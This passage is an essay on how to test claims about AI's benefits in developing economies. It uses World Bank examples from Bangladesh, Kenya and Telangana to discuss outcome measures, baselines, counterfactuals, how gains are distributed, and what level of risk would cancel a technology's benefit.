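One test of a claim about technology's benefits is whether it measures an outcome. The World Bank's case for AI includes many concrete examples. In one, from Bangladesh, AI-generated images let clinics screen 40% more patients a day for eye disease caused by diabetes. The outcome that matters is how many people keep their sight, which this figure doesn't measure. The Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

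The choice of baseline can make a modest result look impressive. Gill writes that even under the worst-case estimates, potential growth in developing economies would rise above the average for the first half of the 2020s. That average is a low baseline because those years include the pandemic.

Judging a technology's effect also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, and the Bank says this has helped reduce a backlog. The AI's contribution depends on how fast the backlog would have shrunk if clerks had assigned the same cases to the same mediators.

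Reports that people gained "as much as" some amount often leave out how the gains were distributed. For example, AI weather forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana saved some farmers as much as $560 each, but that is the top of the range, and an average farmer may have saved far less.

No data series can measure the risk of something that has never happened. But anyone making a hopeful claim about a technology can calculate how large a yearly risk would cancel the benefit, like the 0.4% in the example of child deaths, and then explain why the real risk is lower. Someone who thinks a technology should be stopped can calculate how many lives it would have to save to be worth its dangers.
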